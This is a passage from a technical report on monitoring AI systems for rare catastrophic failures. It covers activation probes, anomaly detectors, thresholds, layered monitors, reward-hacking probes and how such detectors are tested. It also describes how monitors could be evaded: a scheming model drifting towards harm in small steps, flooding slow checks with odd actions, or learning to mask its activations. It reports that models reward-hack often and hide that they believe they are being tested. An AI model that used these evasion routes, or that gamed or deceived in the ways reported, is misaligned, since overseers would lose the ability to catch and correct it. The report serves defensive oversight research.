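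Bates and colleagues therefore developed a stricter version whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of developers, such as 95%. For a single threshold, this means leaving a margin. If the developers set the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth, the actual false alarm rate will be below 1% about 97% of the time, but the detector will catch fewer failures.

A p-value of 0.001 doesn't mean that a case has a 0.1% chance of being harmless. In the opening example, about 10,000 harmless actions a day would have p-values that low.

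#### Choosing by expected cost

The operator could instead compare the cost of a slow check with the expected cost of skipping it. Suppose one action in 10 million is catastrophic, and a slow check costs $1 and always stops a catastrophic action. Then checking a randomly chosen action breaks even if a catastrophe costs $10 million.

If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, leaving a random action unchecked has an expected cost of $10,000. The operator should then skip the check only if the score shows that a catastrophe is at least 10,000 times less likely than usual. If the detector passes nearly all harmless actions, a passing score can show this only if the detector catches about 99.99% of catastrophic ones. Without good evidence for such a rate, the operator should, by this calculation, check every action.

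The definition of a catastrophe as something that must never occur, taken literally, leads to the same conclusion, because no saving could justify any risk. An operator who can't check everything has to accept some risk. The best threshold is then probably the lowest one the budget for slow checks allows.

The choice can be very different for lesser harms. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They weighted the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, partly because real attacks are very rare. Those weights would make no sense for an event that must not happen even once.

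### When ordinary use changes

A threshold can meet its target false positive rate overall and still raise far too many false alarms for some users. When Kisielewicz and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless web requests, one model flagged none of the requests from 11 of the 21 busiest sites in the test, but 88% of those from another site, whose software kept sending a stray pair of curly brackets.

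The overall false positive rate can also change if a new kind of use becomes popular, because a detector may flag harmless responses that are unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues' simple method flagged up to 92% of such responses. Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 1%, and the operator launches a feature that soon makes up 5% of all use. If all of the new use is harmless but the detector flags 60% of it, the overall rate rises to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 4%. The operator then needs about four times as many slow checks.

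Kisielewicz and colleagues recommend a separate budget for each service. An operator can also update the trusted set with recent cases that the slow detector has cleared. That set should include a random sample of unflagged actions, since the flagged ones aren't typical. But if the slow detector clears something it shouldn't, the fast detector will learn to treat it as normal. Axelsson notes that attackers can gradually train anomaly detectors to accept an attack. A scheming model might do the same by moving towards harmful behaviour in small steps.

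### Repeated tests on one answer

A detector that scores every token separately will raise many false alarms even if it flags only 1 in 10,000 harmless tokens. If the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an answer of 1,000 tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

An agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task will almost certainly trigger a false alarm if tokens are independent. In practice, neighbouring tokens share most of their context, and false alarms tend to cluster. This usually lowers the chance of a false alarm during the task, but it's hard to know by how much.

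One way to reduce false alarms is to average the scores of neighbouring tokens, so that a single strange token can't cause an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues averaged over 16 tokens when they trained their probe. When running it, they switched to a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number. Averaging works well for harmful text that spans many tokens, but it weakens the signal from brief anomalies.

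Another remedy is to set the threshold on the highest token score in each trusted answer or conversation. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) did this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, using scores from separate models that judge the output as it appears. With 999 safe outputs and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, their basic rule picks the most sensitive threshold that flags at most nine of them. The tokens don't have to be independent, because the rule counts only whole outputs.

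However, the outputs used to set the threshold have to be similar in length to later ones. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe that relied on the highest token scores. It flagged 1.12% of short harmless prompts but 82.14% of harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, probably in large part because longer prompts have many more chances to produce a high score. Another of their probes took averages over windows of ten tokens before picking the highest, and its false positive rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.23%.

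#### Sequential tests

A sequential test accumulates evidence as the output grows, in a way that allows for repeated looks. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) describes a common type:

1. Start with an evidence score of 1.
2. After each observation, multiply the score by a factor that averages at most 1 when the behaviour is harmless, whatever came before.
3. Raise the alarm if the score ever reaches 1/α.

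The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α, however long the test runs. Suppose a detector flags 1% of harmless steps, whatever came before. The test could multiply the evidence by 20.8 after a flag and by 0.8 otherwise, since these factors average to 1 on harmless steps (0.01 × 20.8 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 1). With α at 1%, the alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 100. One flag at the start raises the evidence to 20.8, and two in a row raise it to about 433.

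The test doesn't require independence, but the factor's average must stay at or below 1 given everything that has happened so far. This is hard to guarantee for neighbouring tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) looks for attempts to leak a model's weights through its responses, and it therefore updates the evidence only once per response.

Sequential tests can also react faster than separate tests on each token. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used a related method to detect when a model starts hallucinating. At the same false alarm rate, this method raised the alarm after an average of 11–13 tokens, compared with 31 for a method that tested each token separately. These averages exclude the hallucinations that a method missed.

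But sequential tests aren't always worth the added complexity. Schirmer and colleagues found that a single threshold was competitive with them and raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through an incorrect solution to a maths problem. Accumulating evidence also works best when a failure produces several signs before it does harm. In the example with flags, an agent that deleted a company's backups in one anomalous step would not set off the alarm.

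### What to do after an alarm

The system has to hold the flagged action until the slow detector finishes. If each check takes ten minutes, 100,000 flags a day will keep about 700 checks running at all times, and each user with a false alarm will wait at least ten minutes. Letting the action proceed and reviewing it afterwards would avoid the wait. This is reasonable for many web attacks, but it doesn't help when the action can't be undone.

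When waiting isn't practical, the system can give a fallback answer, such as a refusal or a reply from a weaker model that the operator trusts. This suits a chatbot, since a false alarm means one user gets a worse answer. An agent halfway through moving a database needs a more carefully designed fallback, because stopping there could leave the data in a worse state than finishing or never starting.

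An attacker can also use up the slow stage's limited capacity. Kisielewicz and colleagues added about 3,000 characters of meaningless padding to harmless web requests, and one model then flagged 97% of them. A slow stage that can handle ten requests a second would fill up at about 200 ordinary requests a second, but at only about ten padded requests a second. An untrusted AI might similarly overload it by taking many strange but harmless actions. If the operator responded by raising the threshold, a harmful action would be more likely to go unflagged.

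Human reviewers are even scarcer. If someone spent five minutes on each of the 100,000 flags, the operator would need over 1,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. The reviewers would probably also stop paying attention. Axelsson found no experiments on this with security staff, but studies of plant operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Even after the slow detector has cleared most of the flags in the earlier example, about 99% of the cases that reach a person are false alarms. The operator could mix staged failures into the queue to check that reviewers are still looking carefully.

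The strongest response is to stop the whole system. The Alignment Research Center suggests shutting down a model that appears to be turning on its operators and retraining it on the case that revealed this. Nobody could do this 100,000 times a day, so a shutdown would usually have to wait until the slow detector confirmed the alarm. A shutdown can also be dangerous, as in the earlier example of an AI landing an aircraft. If one shutdown in 100,000 led to a disaster, shutting the system down for every flag would cause about one disaster a day, as many as the detector was supposed to prevent.

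## Fast activation monitors in use

Some AI companies already run two-stage checks that start with a model's activations. The best-documented ones, at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, look for people trying to misuse a model. They show that a quick score computed from activations can be useful at the scale of a commercial chatbot. In both systems, though, the score comes from a supervised probe trained on examples of the misuse developers wanted to catch, not from an anomaly detector.

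### Anthropic's filter for weapons questions

In the final version of Anthropic's jailbreak filter, a probe replaces the small model that used to screen every conversation. The filter is meant to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from giving people detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, the filter works like this:

1. At each token, join the activations from all the layers into one long vector x.
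2. Calculate the score w·x + b, where w and b are numbers learned in training.
3. Keep a running average of the scores as the conversation continues.
4. If the average exceeds a threshold, send the conversation to a second model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.
5. Add 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the second model's score, and block the answer if the total is too high.

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the first two steps need only about 190,000 multiplications per token. The full Mahalanobis distance needs about 90 times as many for a single layer.

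Training the probe was harder because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to score the conversation before it ends. Most harmful conversations begin harmlessly, so if every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give harmless openings high scores. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the probe's averaged score at that point. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training then hardly penalises a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful conversation, but heavily penalises a high score anywhere in a harmless conversation.

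The probe learned to predict labels from a larger, slower classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, so it is close to what ARC means by a fast detector. Unlike in ARC's setting, Anthropic could generate as many examples of harmful conversations as it needed.

Anthropic tested the filter on real traffic in December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic for the second stage, which cleared about 99% of it, so the whole filter would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those refusals would presumably have been correct, so the filter's false positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

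The filter used 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's previous one. If the previous filter added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model, as the original published version did, the new one adds a little under 1%.

The probe also did well by itself on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people attempted jailbreaks. With a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through. These tests cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so they provide little evidence about very long ones. A running average keeps a long conversation from diluting a harmful passage, but every extra token is another chance for a false alarm.

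Two stages help less if they make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores matched the second model's less closely than two text-reading models' scores matched each other, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's score with the second model's also worked better than using either alone. This is good evidence for including activations in a monitor, whatever method turns them into a score.

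People then spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the complete system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. None of the anomaly detectors described so far has gone through a comparable test.

### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues built probes that check prompts to Gemini for requests for help with a cyberattack. Their findings guided the misuse probes that Google now runs on publicly available versions of Gemini. The probes in the study examine only the prompt, so they can't detect anything the model starts to do while it writes its answer.

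The main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini can accept about a million tokens, and the harmful request might take up only a few dozen of them. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed about 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks inside long prompts. A probe that relied on the highest token scores could instead flag most harmless long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues chose a design that is a compromise between the two. A small neural network processes each token's activations from one middle layer. The probe then uses learned weights to compute weighted averages over ten neighbouring tokens, and the highest average becomes the score. Kramár and colleagues trained this probe only on short prompts. Training a different probe on long prompts gave a slightly lower overall error but cost 22 times as much.

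They compared the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they asked to classify the same prompts:

| Type of error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged short, ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged long, harmless prompts | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Flagged short, harmless questions about cybersecurity | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.58% | 8.58% |
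| Missed attacks inside long prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks that another AI had worked into a story | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe's results are impressive given that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash, but it did much worse than Flash on the last two rows. Its training set contained no attacks disguised as stories, and the multi-message attacks in the test differed from those in its training set. The main weakness of a supervised probe is that it does worse on attacks unlike its training examples, and this happened here even though the developers knew what kind of harm they were looking for.

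Some of the misses also come from the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set mainly to avoid false alarms on ordinary prompts.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Flash in a system that passes prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to Flash. When Flash judged about 8% of the prompts, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

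### Monitoring the model's own behaviour

Misuse is easier to detect than misbehavior by an agent, because a harmful request usually leaves evidence in the conversation and the model isn't trying to hide it. A catastrophe detector may lack this advantage.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which the company uses on its internal traffic. The system has four automated layers:

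- Layer 0 consists of activation probes.
- Layer 1 is an AI model that acts as a reviewer.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.

Human responders come after these layers and are meant to intervene before an incident gets worse. OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to get past the monitors. "Activation probe" normally means a supervised classifier, so the first layer is probably not an anomaly detector.

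More layers can make a very expensive final check affordable. Suppose the probes flag 5% of an agent's actions, the reviewer passes on 2% of those, and the investigative agent passes on 2% of what it receives. Suppose also that the three later layers cost 0.5, 20 and 1,000 times as much as the action they check. The added cost per action is then

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 20 + 0.00002 × 1,000 = 0.065,

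or 6.5% of the cost of the action. Sending everything that the probes flag straight to the final check would instead cost 50 times as much as the action. The same is true of Anthropic's probe, whose 5.5% flag rate is affordable only because the second model is cheap.

Each layer can miss a real failure. If each of the four catches 95% of the failures that reach it, people will hear about only 81% of all real failures.

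If developers penalised a model in training every time a probe flagged it, the model might learn to change its activations instead of its behaviour. OpenAI discusses how to monitor agents without giving them this incentive. Penalising flags from an anomaly detector could similarly teach the model to misbehave in ways that leave its activations looking normal.

#### Detecting reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the developers wanted, for example by stealing the answers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports on probes that detect it in the open-source models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

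On three common tests of AI agents, 50–96% of the models' attempts involved reward hacking. These figures include fairly mild behaviour, such as copying a solution from memory when instructed to solve the problem.

The researchers used simple synthetic examples of code to find a direction in activation space, subtracting averages much as Anthropic did for its sleeper agents. They then searched internet text for passages with the strongest signal in that direction. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an AI that hid information in an image to cheat at converting aerial photographs to maps and back. Neither passage resembles the coding examples, so the direction probably represents something like cheating in general.

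Goodfire reports that the probes also work well outside their training data, and detect some cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. It suggests using them to pause a run while the agent is cheating, or to find and fix tasks that can't be completed honestly.

The high rate of cheating would be a serious problem for an anomaly detector. If developers used the agents' ordinary attempts as the trusted set, at least half of that set would be cheating, and the detector would learn to treat cheating as normal. To avoid this, developers would have to find the honest attempts first, which takes much the same labelling that a supervised probe needs.

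It also makes reward hacking a far easier target than a catastrophe. If half of all attempts involve cheating, and a probe catches 90% of those while flagging 5% of honest attempts, about 95% of its alarms will be real. If only one attempt in 10 million were harmful, the same probe would raise more than half a million false alarms for each real one.

### Monitors that translate activations into text

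Anthropic has also developed a way to describe activations in words. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a model's answers and written reasoning may reveal less as more of its thinking happens internally. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

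*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate activations into text. The method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a vector of activations into a written description, and the second is trained to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

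The method doesn't require anyone to label activations as safe or dangerous. In principle, it could solve the biggest problem with anomaly scores, which is that they can't distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. Suppose an AI defends the vault with nanobots. Its activations may be as unfamiliar as if it had tampered with the cameras, but a reviewer who read "building a swarm to stop the robber" would know which it had done.

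Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated the audit's findings with independent methods. In a separate test, AI investigators given these descriptions were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

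An operator would have to be careful about relying on these descriptions, because the training rewards only reconstruction and does not directly require them to be true or even readable. In practice they are readable and become more informative with training, but a description could still capture most of a vector and omit a small component that matters. Keeping only the top principal components has a similar problem, because it hides failures in the discarded directions.

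The descriptions also take a lot of compute. The describing model is a copy of the model being monitored, so each token of a description takes about as much compute as a token of the monitored model's answer. If each description is 100 tokens long, describing the activations at every token of an answer would take about 100 times as much compute as writing the answer. An operator could instead describe only a few chosen tokens, or only the cases that a faster score has flagged.

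### Choosing between a probe and an anomaly detector

When developers have good examples of a failure, a supervised probe is clearly better, as it was in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The probe has learned which direction to measure, so ordinary variation in the other directions doesn't obscure the signal.

The earlier example of 4,096 independent activations shows how large this advantage can be. A failure shifts the activations by five standard deviations in one direction, and the threshold flags 1% of harmless cases. The Mahalanobis distance then catches about 2% of failures. The probe's result depends on the angle between the direction it learned and the direction of the actual shift:

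| Angle between the two directions | Detection rate of the probe |
|---|---|
| 0° | 99.6% |
| 45° | 89% |
| 60° | 57% |
| 80° | 7% |
| 90° | 1% |

So the developers' examples don't need to match the real failure closely. A probe whose direction is 60 degrees from that of the real failure still does far better than the Mahalanobis distance, and even one that is 80 degrees off does somewhat better. But if the examples have nothing in common with the real failure, the probe will probably be useless, because two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within two degrees of perpendicular.

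The choice therefore depends on whether a catastrophe would share a direction with anything people can stage in advance. The evidence is mixed. Goodfire's simple coding examples were enough to find a signal for many kinds of cheating. But the probe that Johnston and colleagues trained on common misconceptions did worse than guessing on their addition questions, where the Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect.

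A general probe for deception or cheating also relies on the model representing its own action as deception or cheating. If the model represents the action as right, or doesn't represent that its plan will kill people, the probe may have no signal to detect. An anomaly detector could still flag the plan if it led to unfamiliar activations.

The two methods also tend to respond differently when the inputs change. A probe may give a low score to a kind of attack it wasn't trained on, as the Gemini probe often did with attacks disguised as stories. An anomaly detector is more likely to flag any unfamiliar input, including harmless ones. In a two-stage check, these false alarms are usually better than missed attacks because the second stage can correct them. But if the detector flags most responses of a new, harmless type, the operator may have to raise the threshold or turn it off.

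Probes also let developers measure how many of the staged failures a given threshold catches. Anthropic set the first-stage threshold in an earlier version of its filter so that the vast majority of its recorded attacks would exceed it. Developers who have an anomaly detector but no examples of failure can measure only the false positive rate.

### Running both

An operator can use both scores, since they rely on activations that the model has already computed. The simplest way to combine the scores is to send an action to the slow detector if either one is high.

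Suppose a probe flags 0.5% of harmless actions. It catches 95% of the kinds of failure that developers expected but only 5% of the kinds they didn't. An anomaly detector flags 1% of harmless actions and catches half of both kinds. If the two make independent mistakes, the combination does this:

| Monitor | Expected failures caught | Unexpected failures caught | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
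| Probe | 95% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Anomaly detector | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Either one | 97.5% | 52.5% | About 1.5% |

Adding the anomaly detector roughly triples the number of slow checks and helps little with expected failures, so its value comes almost entirely from catching unexpected ones. A company that filters weapons questions has good reason to leave it out, because the company knows what it is looking for and refuses thousands of queries a day at most. An operator worried about an unprecedented failure has more reason to include it, provided that it catches a reasonable share of such failures. This example assumes that it catches 50% of them, but the results on quirky models suggest that this figure could be far too high.

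If the operator can run only a fixed number of slow checks, using more of them on anomalies leaves fewer for the probe, so its threshold can't be set as low. It would make sense to give the probe most of the checks where staged examples are realistic, and the anomaly detector a larger share where they aren't.

The detectors could also improve each other over time. When the slow detector confirms that an anomaly was a real failure, developers can use it as a labelled example to train the probe to detect similar cases. They can add harmless anomalies to the trusted set so that the anomaly detector stops flagging them. This would work best for failures that come in many minor versions, such as reward hacking. If no milder version precedes a catastrophe, developers have no examples to train the probe on, and the slow detector checks the first case only if the anomaly detector flags it.

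## Testing a detector for failures that almost never happen

An operator who relies on an anomaly detector to flag a first catastrophe needs good evidence that it will. Developers can't wait for catastrophes to get this evidence, so they have to stage failures or try to calculate how likely the detector is to miss a catastrophe. The fifth premise is that they can learn enough this way to justify relying on the detector.

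### Why a high AUROC isn't enough

Suppose 1% of harmless cases score higher than every failure, and the other 99% score lower than every failure. A randomly chosen failure then outscores a randomly chosen harmless case 99% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.99. But at any false positive rate below 1%, the threshold is above every failure's score, so the detector catches none of them. An operator with 10 million actions a day would have to run about 100,000 slow checks a day to catch any failures.

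A detector with a much lower AUROC could be more useful. Suppose half of all failures score higher than every harmless case, while the other half get the same range of scores as harmless cases:

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate | Detection rate at a 2% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some harmless cases outscore every failure | 0.99 | 0% | 100% |
| Half the failures outscore every harmless case | 0.75 | 50% | 51% |

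The better choice depends on the highest false positive rate the operator can tolerate, so a test should report the detection rate at that level. If a slow check takes 1,000 times the resources of an action, that level is probably 0.1% or lower.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar gap in a real test. Just after an AI agent read tool output containing malicious instructions, a supervised probe used the agent's activations to predict whether it would obey them. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold chosen beforehand and meant to flag 5% of safe cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts.

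Precision, the share of alarms that are real, can also mislead because it depends on how common failures are in the test. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16–86% of the test cases. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real. At the same threshold, its precision would be about 80% in a test set that was half attacks.

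The false positive rate depends on which harmless cases the testers include, but not on how common failures are. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, precision at a 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

### How many cases a test needs

If a detector misses 1% of failures, the chance that it catches 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if developers test it on 300 failures and see no misses, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, after n independent cases with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. It also applies to false alarms.

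| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

Developers therefore need about 30,000 harmless cases with no alarm to show that the false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000. A detector has a good chance of passing this test only if its true rate is well below that target. The chance of no alarm in 30,000 cases is about 5% if the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, and about 74% if it is 1 in 100,000.

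A system that takes 10 million actions a day takes 30,000 in about four minutes. Developers don't have to run the slow detector on all of them. Real failures are so rare that nearly every action is harmless, so developers need to check only the ones that the detector flags.

The test cases must also be independent, which is harder to achieve. Thirty thousand actions from 100 long tasks are much weaker evidence than one action from each of 30,000 tasks, because actions within a task resemble each other. Gao therefore counts each task as one case. In one experiment, this left only 23 harmless cases for setting a threshold. Showing with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is even as low as 10% requires at least 29, so Gao set no threshold and reported that the data couldn't support one.

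Failures are much harder to collect. By the earlier cost calculation, an operator facing a $100 billion catastrophe might need a detector that catches 99.99% of failures. To show that a detector is this reliable, developers would have to stage about 30,000 independent failures and see it miss none.

A limit on the miss rate estimated from staged failures would apply only to failures that come from the same source. Suppose testers build ten kinds of failure, with 30 examples of each, and the detector catches all 300. For new examples of those ten kinds, the miss rate is probably below 1%. But the test contains only ten kinds, and catching all ten is consistent with a detector that misses up to 26% of kinds completely. Even the 26% assumes that the testers drew the ten kinds at random from all the ways an AI could cause a catastrophe. In practice they would build the ones they thought of, so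 the test sets no statistical limit on how often the detector would miss the rest.

### Design faults that inflate the results

Even a test with plenty of cases can make a detector look much better than it is. One common reason is that the detector can identify failures by a superficial feature, such as the names in the first quirky models. In the AgentDojo benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues used, one language model produced 81% of the runs in which an attack succeeded, so a detector could do well by recognising runs from that model. It could also recognise fixed phrases in the attacks.

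To check for such cues, testers can train a simple classifier on the text alone. If it separates the failures from the harmless cases, they should add harmless cases with the same cues, such as attacks the model read but ignored. Gao points out that activations are a fixed function of the text the model has read, so they can't contain information that isn't in that text. A test can show whether activations make the information easier to extract.

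Testers can also inflate the result by trying every layer and reporting the best one. Suppose a score is useless at all 32 layers of a model, and the test has 40 failures and 40 harmless cases. If the layers' errors are independent, the best layer will have an average AUROC of about 0.63 by chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect would be somewhat smaller. Developers should choose the layer beforehand, using harmless data or kinds of failure that don't appear in the final test.

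Test results can also mislead when the trusted set differs from the test set in difficulty or in the balance of correct answers. If the trusted examples are all easy and the failures are all hard, a detector may just recognise hard questions. The harmless test cases should therefore match the failures in difficulty, length, subject and the share of yes answers.

But a perfectly matched test shows little about how a detector will perform when ordinary use changes. In one of Gao's experiments, thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 19–20% on the test cases. Abbasi and colleagues found that the detectors that had done best on familiar tools fell behind others when agents used mostly unfamiliar ones. So developers should also test detectors on harmless changes, such as new tools, and report those results separately.

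If all the failures share one trigger, the test shows only that the detector can find that trigger. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, where none did better than chance (AUROC 0.47–0.52), though one of them reached 0.996 when it was both trained and tested on the second benchmark. These were mostly supervised detectors that read records of tool calls, but an anomaly detector could have the same weakness if its designers tuned it on one trigger. A good test therefore uses many triggers and several ways of planting each fault.

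### Fixing the detector before building the failures

Developers can avoid several of these faults by settling every detail of the detector before anyone builds the failures it will face. One possible protocol uses two teams:

1. The detector team chooses the layers, the score and the trusted set, using only harmless data. It sets the threshold to give the false positive rate that the operator can afford.
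2. Both teams agree on what would count as a pass, including how many kinds of failure the test needs and how many examples of each.
3. The detector team hands over its code and can no longer change it.
4. The failure team builds the failures, along with matching harmless cases. It confirms that the model really does misbehave in each failure.
5. The teams run the detector once. They report the false positive rate and the detection rate for each kind of failure, with confidence limits, alongside the results of a text-only classifier.
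6. If the detector team changes anything afterwards, the failure team builds new failures for the next test.

If the failure team plants a fault by fine-tuning, the fine-tuning also changes the model's activations on ordinary inputs, so the detector's mean and covariance have to come from trusted examples run through the altered model. The procedure for calculating them and setting the threshold stays fixed.

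Agreeing on a minimum test size beforehand makes it harder to explain away an inadequate test. Gao had required at least 40 failures in the agent experiment but got 38, so the paper labels that test as having insufficient support.

The failure team could run a second round after studying the detector's code. That round would better represent a scheming AI that knows how its operators monitor it. Developers can also add recorded incidents to the test, as OpenAI does when it tests its monitors. Real incidents are less artificial than staged ones, but they cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

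### Estimating the chance of a failure nobody has seen

Tests that use staged failures will always leave out the failures nobody imagined. ARC hopes to avoid this by calculating the probability of a catastrophe from the model's structure, without needing an example of one.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which the slow detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

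In principle, the same approach could test a fast detector. Developers would estimate the probability that the slow detector flags an action that the fast one passes. This is the event they most want to rule out, and they might never see it in a test.

Even a rough estimate of this kind might be enough to tell a scheming model from a harmless one. The Alignment Research Center argues that a scheming model will occasionally mistake a test for the real world and act catastrophically, even if this happens too rarely for testers to see it. A harmless model is extremely unlikely to do something as complicated as causing a catastrophe by accident.

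#### Layer-by-layer Gaussian modelling

One of ARC's simplest methods treats the model and the slow detector as a single network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe. It works as follows:

1. Describe the inputs with a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean and a covariance matrix.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance that the next layer's activations would have.
3. Pretend that those activations are Gaussian too, and repeat step 2 for each later layer.
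4. At the end, read off the probability that the output is 1.

The Mahalanobis distance also uses a mean and a covariance matrix, but developers measure those on trusted examples. Here developers calculate the mean and covariance from the network's weights, so the result could in theory reflect behaviour that no example has shown.

The weakness is in step 3, because the Gaussian approximation is worst in the tail, where the catastrophes are. Suppose a neuron receives a value from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and replaces negative values with zero. Its output then has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. The true probability that the output exceeds 3 is about 1 in 740. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the output gives about 1 in 240,000, which is more than 300 times too low.

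Modelling one layer at a time also discards information about how the network computed its values. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network that calculates a complicated yes-or-no property of its input, calculates it again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two answers match. They always match, but the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% probability that the network outputs 1.

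Modelling all the layers together raises another problem. If the model of the activations includes combinations that no real input can produce, a network that checks its own consistency can make the estimated probability of a catastrophe badly wrong. A model limited to possible combinations can't give a catastrophe any probability unless some input causes one, and it may be too hard to determine whether such an input exists. ARC considers the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed for these reasons. It also acknowledged that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

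### Rare outputs in small language models

Importance sampling means testing mostly on inputs that are likely to cause the failure, then correcting for how rare those inputs really are. Suppose a model always fails when a certain word appears, and the word appears in one input in a million. Testers could include it in half of their inputs and count each failure as 0.000002 of a failure. The average per input would be 0.5 × 0.000002, or one in a million, which matches the true failure rate.

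*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this approach with methods that extrapolate from activations. Wu and Hilton used three language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text. A "failure" meant that the model predicted one particular token. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text to find tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then estimated these probabilities with each method, limited to 65,536 runs.

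The best activation method splits each vector of activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs. With 65,536 vectors, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method estimates the rare token's probability as the share of them that would produce it. Both versions of importance sampling did better than this method, which did better than random testing. A simpler method that assumed a Gaussian distribution was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

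Wu and Hilton also tested their methods well, developing and finalising them on four of the eight kinds of text before trying the other four, where the results were similar.

Importance sampling could help developers estimate how often a detector misses a known kind of failure, by concentrating on inputs that almost get past the detector. But the sampling has to find at least one miss, so it has the same limits as any other search for bad inputs. If a model misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a puzzle that nobody can solve, importance sampling will give an estimated miss rate of zero.

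*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often gave estimates of exactly zero for some of the rarest tokens. The original comparison had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't know in a real test.

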